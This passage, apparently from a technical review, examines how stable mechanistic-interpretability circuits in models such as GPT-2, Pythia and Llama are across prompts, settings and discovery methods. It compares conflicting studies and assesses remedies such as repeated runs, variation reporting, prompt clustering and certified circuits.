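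When a circuit transfers in only one direction, one variant may need everything the other does and more. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for sums of three numbers also covered sums of two, but not the reverse. Overlap predicted transfer poorly, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways.

A circuit can have high faithfulness even when the prompts used to trace it involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues traced one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B on equal numbers of addition and box prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as that of the circuit traced for each task alone. Neither single-task circuit worked on the other task. Of the combined circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. An analyst who saw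 only the combined diagram could easily describe it as one mechanism.

### New settings on the same prompts

Méloux and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and compared seven configurations of EAP and its variants. On the names task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the overlap between one configuration's circuit and the median circuit was only 0.07. This low overlap is less striking given that the circuits had only nine and six edges, with one in common, and their outputs differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. The result is a good reason to check the settings, but weak evidence about circuits that can do the task.

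When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings in GPT-2 small, the circuit also changed with the amount of noise.

Changing the discovery method can change even the best-known parts of a circuit. On the names task, *CircuitKIT* found that the EAP family of methods recovered the heads in Wang and colleagues' original circuit. Another method, CD-T, produced a circuit that was about as faithful but contained none of those heads.

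### Interchangeable circuits or unrelated ones?

Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) conclude from this kind of variation that circuits can differ in structure and still perform the same computation. Mahale (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that circuits from different reasonable settings differ in function as well.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models, 70M to 1.4B parameters | GPT-2 small |
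| Task | Copying from a repeated sequence | Names |
| What varied | How common the words are, and the sample | Seven choices, including objective, ablation, measure and threshold |
| Circuits | 75, all from ACDC | 7,561, from EAP and related methods |
| Edges per circuit | About 400 to 3,600 | 10 to 10,000 |
| Overlap | Averages of 0.37 to 0.79 | Median of 0.04 |
| Test of function | Moving circuits and edges to other inputs | Comparing which prompts each circuit gets right |

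Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each model. Circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands (0.385 versus 0.366 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model), so most of the variation came from rerunning the analysis on new prompts.

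The differences had little effect on performance. A circuit from one sample was 99% to 102% as accurate on another sample from the same band. Adding the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits to those found in every condition helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helped that band, which suggests the added edges weren't specialised for that band's words. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

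These results count only the selected edges. Under the looser test, which keeps every outgoing edge of the chosen nodes, accuracy for the edges common to all five conditions was 22 points higher in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest.

Calling the circuits "interchangeable" is still a little too strong. In the largest model, circuits traced on common words scored only 72% on rare ones, while circuits traced on rare words scored 92% on common ones. The circuits for rare words were larger, which may explain the difference. The researchers also swapped residual streams between bands, and the model's answer followed the swapped stream. However, in three of the five models this worked best in the last or second-last layer, where the stream already contains the answer. The transfer results are stronger evidence, especially because the same tests detected a real difference in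 the small transformers trained to use two mechanisms. In those transformers, circuits for the two mechanisms overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one mechanism, and the edges specific to one mechanism didn't help the other.

Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would write the same statement for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. To test this, Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. Just over half produced no circuit. The other 7,561 did, and 52% of those used the same measure. The behaviour was mainly in early layers in 48% of these circuits, in late layers in 44% and in middle layers in the rest.

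Circuit size explains much of this contradiction. Mahale's counts imply that all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges got the "early" label, and these make up three quarters of the "early" labels. Random circuits with at least 1,000 edges touch every component and therefore all get the same label, so the label probably means little for the largest discovered circuits either. With size held fixed, the layer claim still changed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. That 27% includes the large circuits, whose labels never differ. At each size up to 2,000 edges, a statement based on the layers and the circuit's extent changed in 34% to 58% of pairs, so the problem is worst in the smaller diagrams, which people might read.

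Circuit size also affects the median overlap of 4%. In 47% of all pairs, one circuit has at least 25 times as many edges as the other, so their overlap couldn't exceed 4% even if the larger contained the smaller. The median would probably be much higher among circuits of similar size.

Mahale argues that the circuits are not interchangeable, mainly because they succeeded on different prompts. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, meaning both were right or both were wrong. Given their accuracy, chance would produce about 59.7% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

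Some of these circuits may not do the task. A third of them had just ten edges, and average accuracy was as low as 51% at some sizes, about the same as guessing between two names. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%, so weak circuits don't fully explain the low agreement.

However, the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues call interchangeable may look just as unrelated when measured by kappa. In the four larger models, these circuits were 88% to 96% accurate on average. If their mistakes were independent, two circuits would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts, which is close to the measured agreement of 78% to 93%. Low kappa therefore doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. Two circuits could perform the same computation but fail on different prompts because each is missing different minor edges.

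The results therefore don't directly conflict. Different edges are poor evidence of different mechanisms when the method and settings stay the same, and once the settings change, a single circuit doesn't reliably show where in the model a behaviour happens. A direct test would be to apply the transfer tests to circuits from different settings that are similar in size and do the task well.

Another experiment, using the same model and task as Mahale, confirms that circuits with little overlap can perform equally well. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a search to find circuits that do the names task while avoiding edges it had already used. Two of them, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both scored 100% with every other edge set to zero. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues infer that several mechanisms support the task during normal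 operation. However, they optimised each set of edges to solve the task on its own, so the search may have assembled solutions that the intact model doesn't rely on. They also found a circuit with only three edges, which seems unlikely to fully explain how GPT-2 does the task.

### Repeating the analysis and keeping the common edges

The simplest remedy is to run the analysis several times on new prompts and draw only the edges that appear in most runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Only 1% to 2% of the edges found in a single condition appeared in all three of that condition's runs, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges common to all conditions.

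Keeping only the edges that every run finds is too strict. In the largest Pythia model, the edges found in all five conditions kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. If three edges can do the same job and each run finds a different one, even a majority vote discards all three, although at least one is necessary. A circuit reduced in either way therefore needs its own faithfulness test.

Repetition can also take a lot of computation. The 75 ACDC circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or ten hours each. And repetition corrects only for the choice of prompts. In Mahale's study, two settings led to different statements in 73.2% of pairs, and using the same sample of prompts reduced this only to 73.1%. Using the same evaluation measure reduced it to 59%.

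### Reporting how much the circuit varies

Méloux and colleagues suggest publishing the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, along with the variation in the circuit's error. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if the overlap is above 0.8. With a gradient method, the resampling needn't take 100 times the compute, because the analyst can store each prompt's scores and average them in different combinations.

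A fixed threshold of 0.8 favours large circuits. Two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's edges have an expected overlap of about 0.82, so they would pass. It therefore helps to report the overlap expected for random circuits of the same size as well. The index also counts every edge equally, so two circuits that share their most important edges can still score low if they differ in many minor ones.

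Variation in faithfulness between prompts also needs caution, because Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores often come from prompts on which the model itself barely shows the behaviour. If the full model's output differs by 0.02 between the clean and corrupted prompts, and the circuit's differs by 0.06, faithfulness is 3, although the circuit is off by only 0.04.

Mahale proposes listing every combination of settings that a competent analyst could defend and reporting what percentage support the most common conclusion. In the names study, only 41% did. This method reveals fragile claims without requiring anyone to decide which combination is right. But the percentage depends on which combinations are on the list, and an analyst could raise it by adding near-duplicates of a favourable one.

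### Grouping prompts before tracing them

Averaging over more prompts won't help if different prompts use different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which circuits for single prompts of the names task formed recurring "prompt families". Rai and colleagues therefore group the prompts first and trace a circuit for each group. They record which edges account for 99% of each prompt's attribution, compress each record to 20 numbers, and cluster prompts with similar records.

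This separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, at least 87% of the prompts were placed in a group made up mostly of their own variant. In four of the seven pairs, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two pairs.

For the other 129 pairs, the clusters weren't consistently better than random groups. The researchers also had to specify the number of variants within a task, because the method made too many groups when it set the number automatically. An analyst with an unlabelled set of prompts wouldn't know that number. The groups are best treated as hypotheses, which the analyst can test by running each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts.

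### Certifying that edges are stable

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn the vote into a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure deletes each prompt with probability $p$, runs a discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes an edge that appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs and excludes one that is missing from more than $\tau$. For anything in between it abstains, and the edge stays out of the drawing. The guarantee covers up to

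$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the prompt set, where adding, removing or replacing a prompt counts as one change.

The formula holds because the deletions remove all $r$ changed prompts with probability $p^r$, and in those runs the changes make no difference. An edge's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, one change can lower a share of 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority, but two could lower it to 0.31, so $r = 1$. Deleting 99% of the prompts each time would raise $r$ to 59, but would leave only about ten prompts per run from a set of 1,000.

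Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged within this limit, but the calculation guarantees only that its edges remain in a majority of runs. If an edge disappears from every run that includes a new prompt, its share of runs could drop from 100% to 60% with $p = 0.6$. An analyst who repeated the procedure with a threshold of 0.95 would then leave the edge out.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits needed fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits to match their best accuracy: 58% fewer on the names task, 38% fewer on a harder version and 75% fewer on the greater-than task. The researchers tuned $p$ and $\tau$ for each task and reported the best results. The names circuit still had about 4,200 edges, far too many to read, while the greater-than circuit had about 325. Reusing calculations kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single analysis.

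The guarantee covers a few edits to the prompts, but not rewording all of them, choosing another ablation or using another discovery method. If EAP-IG produces the same error on nearly every sample, the procedure will certify that error.
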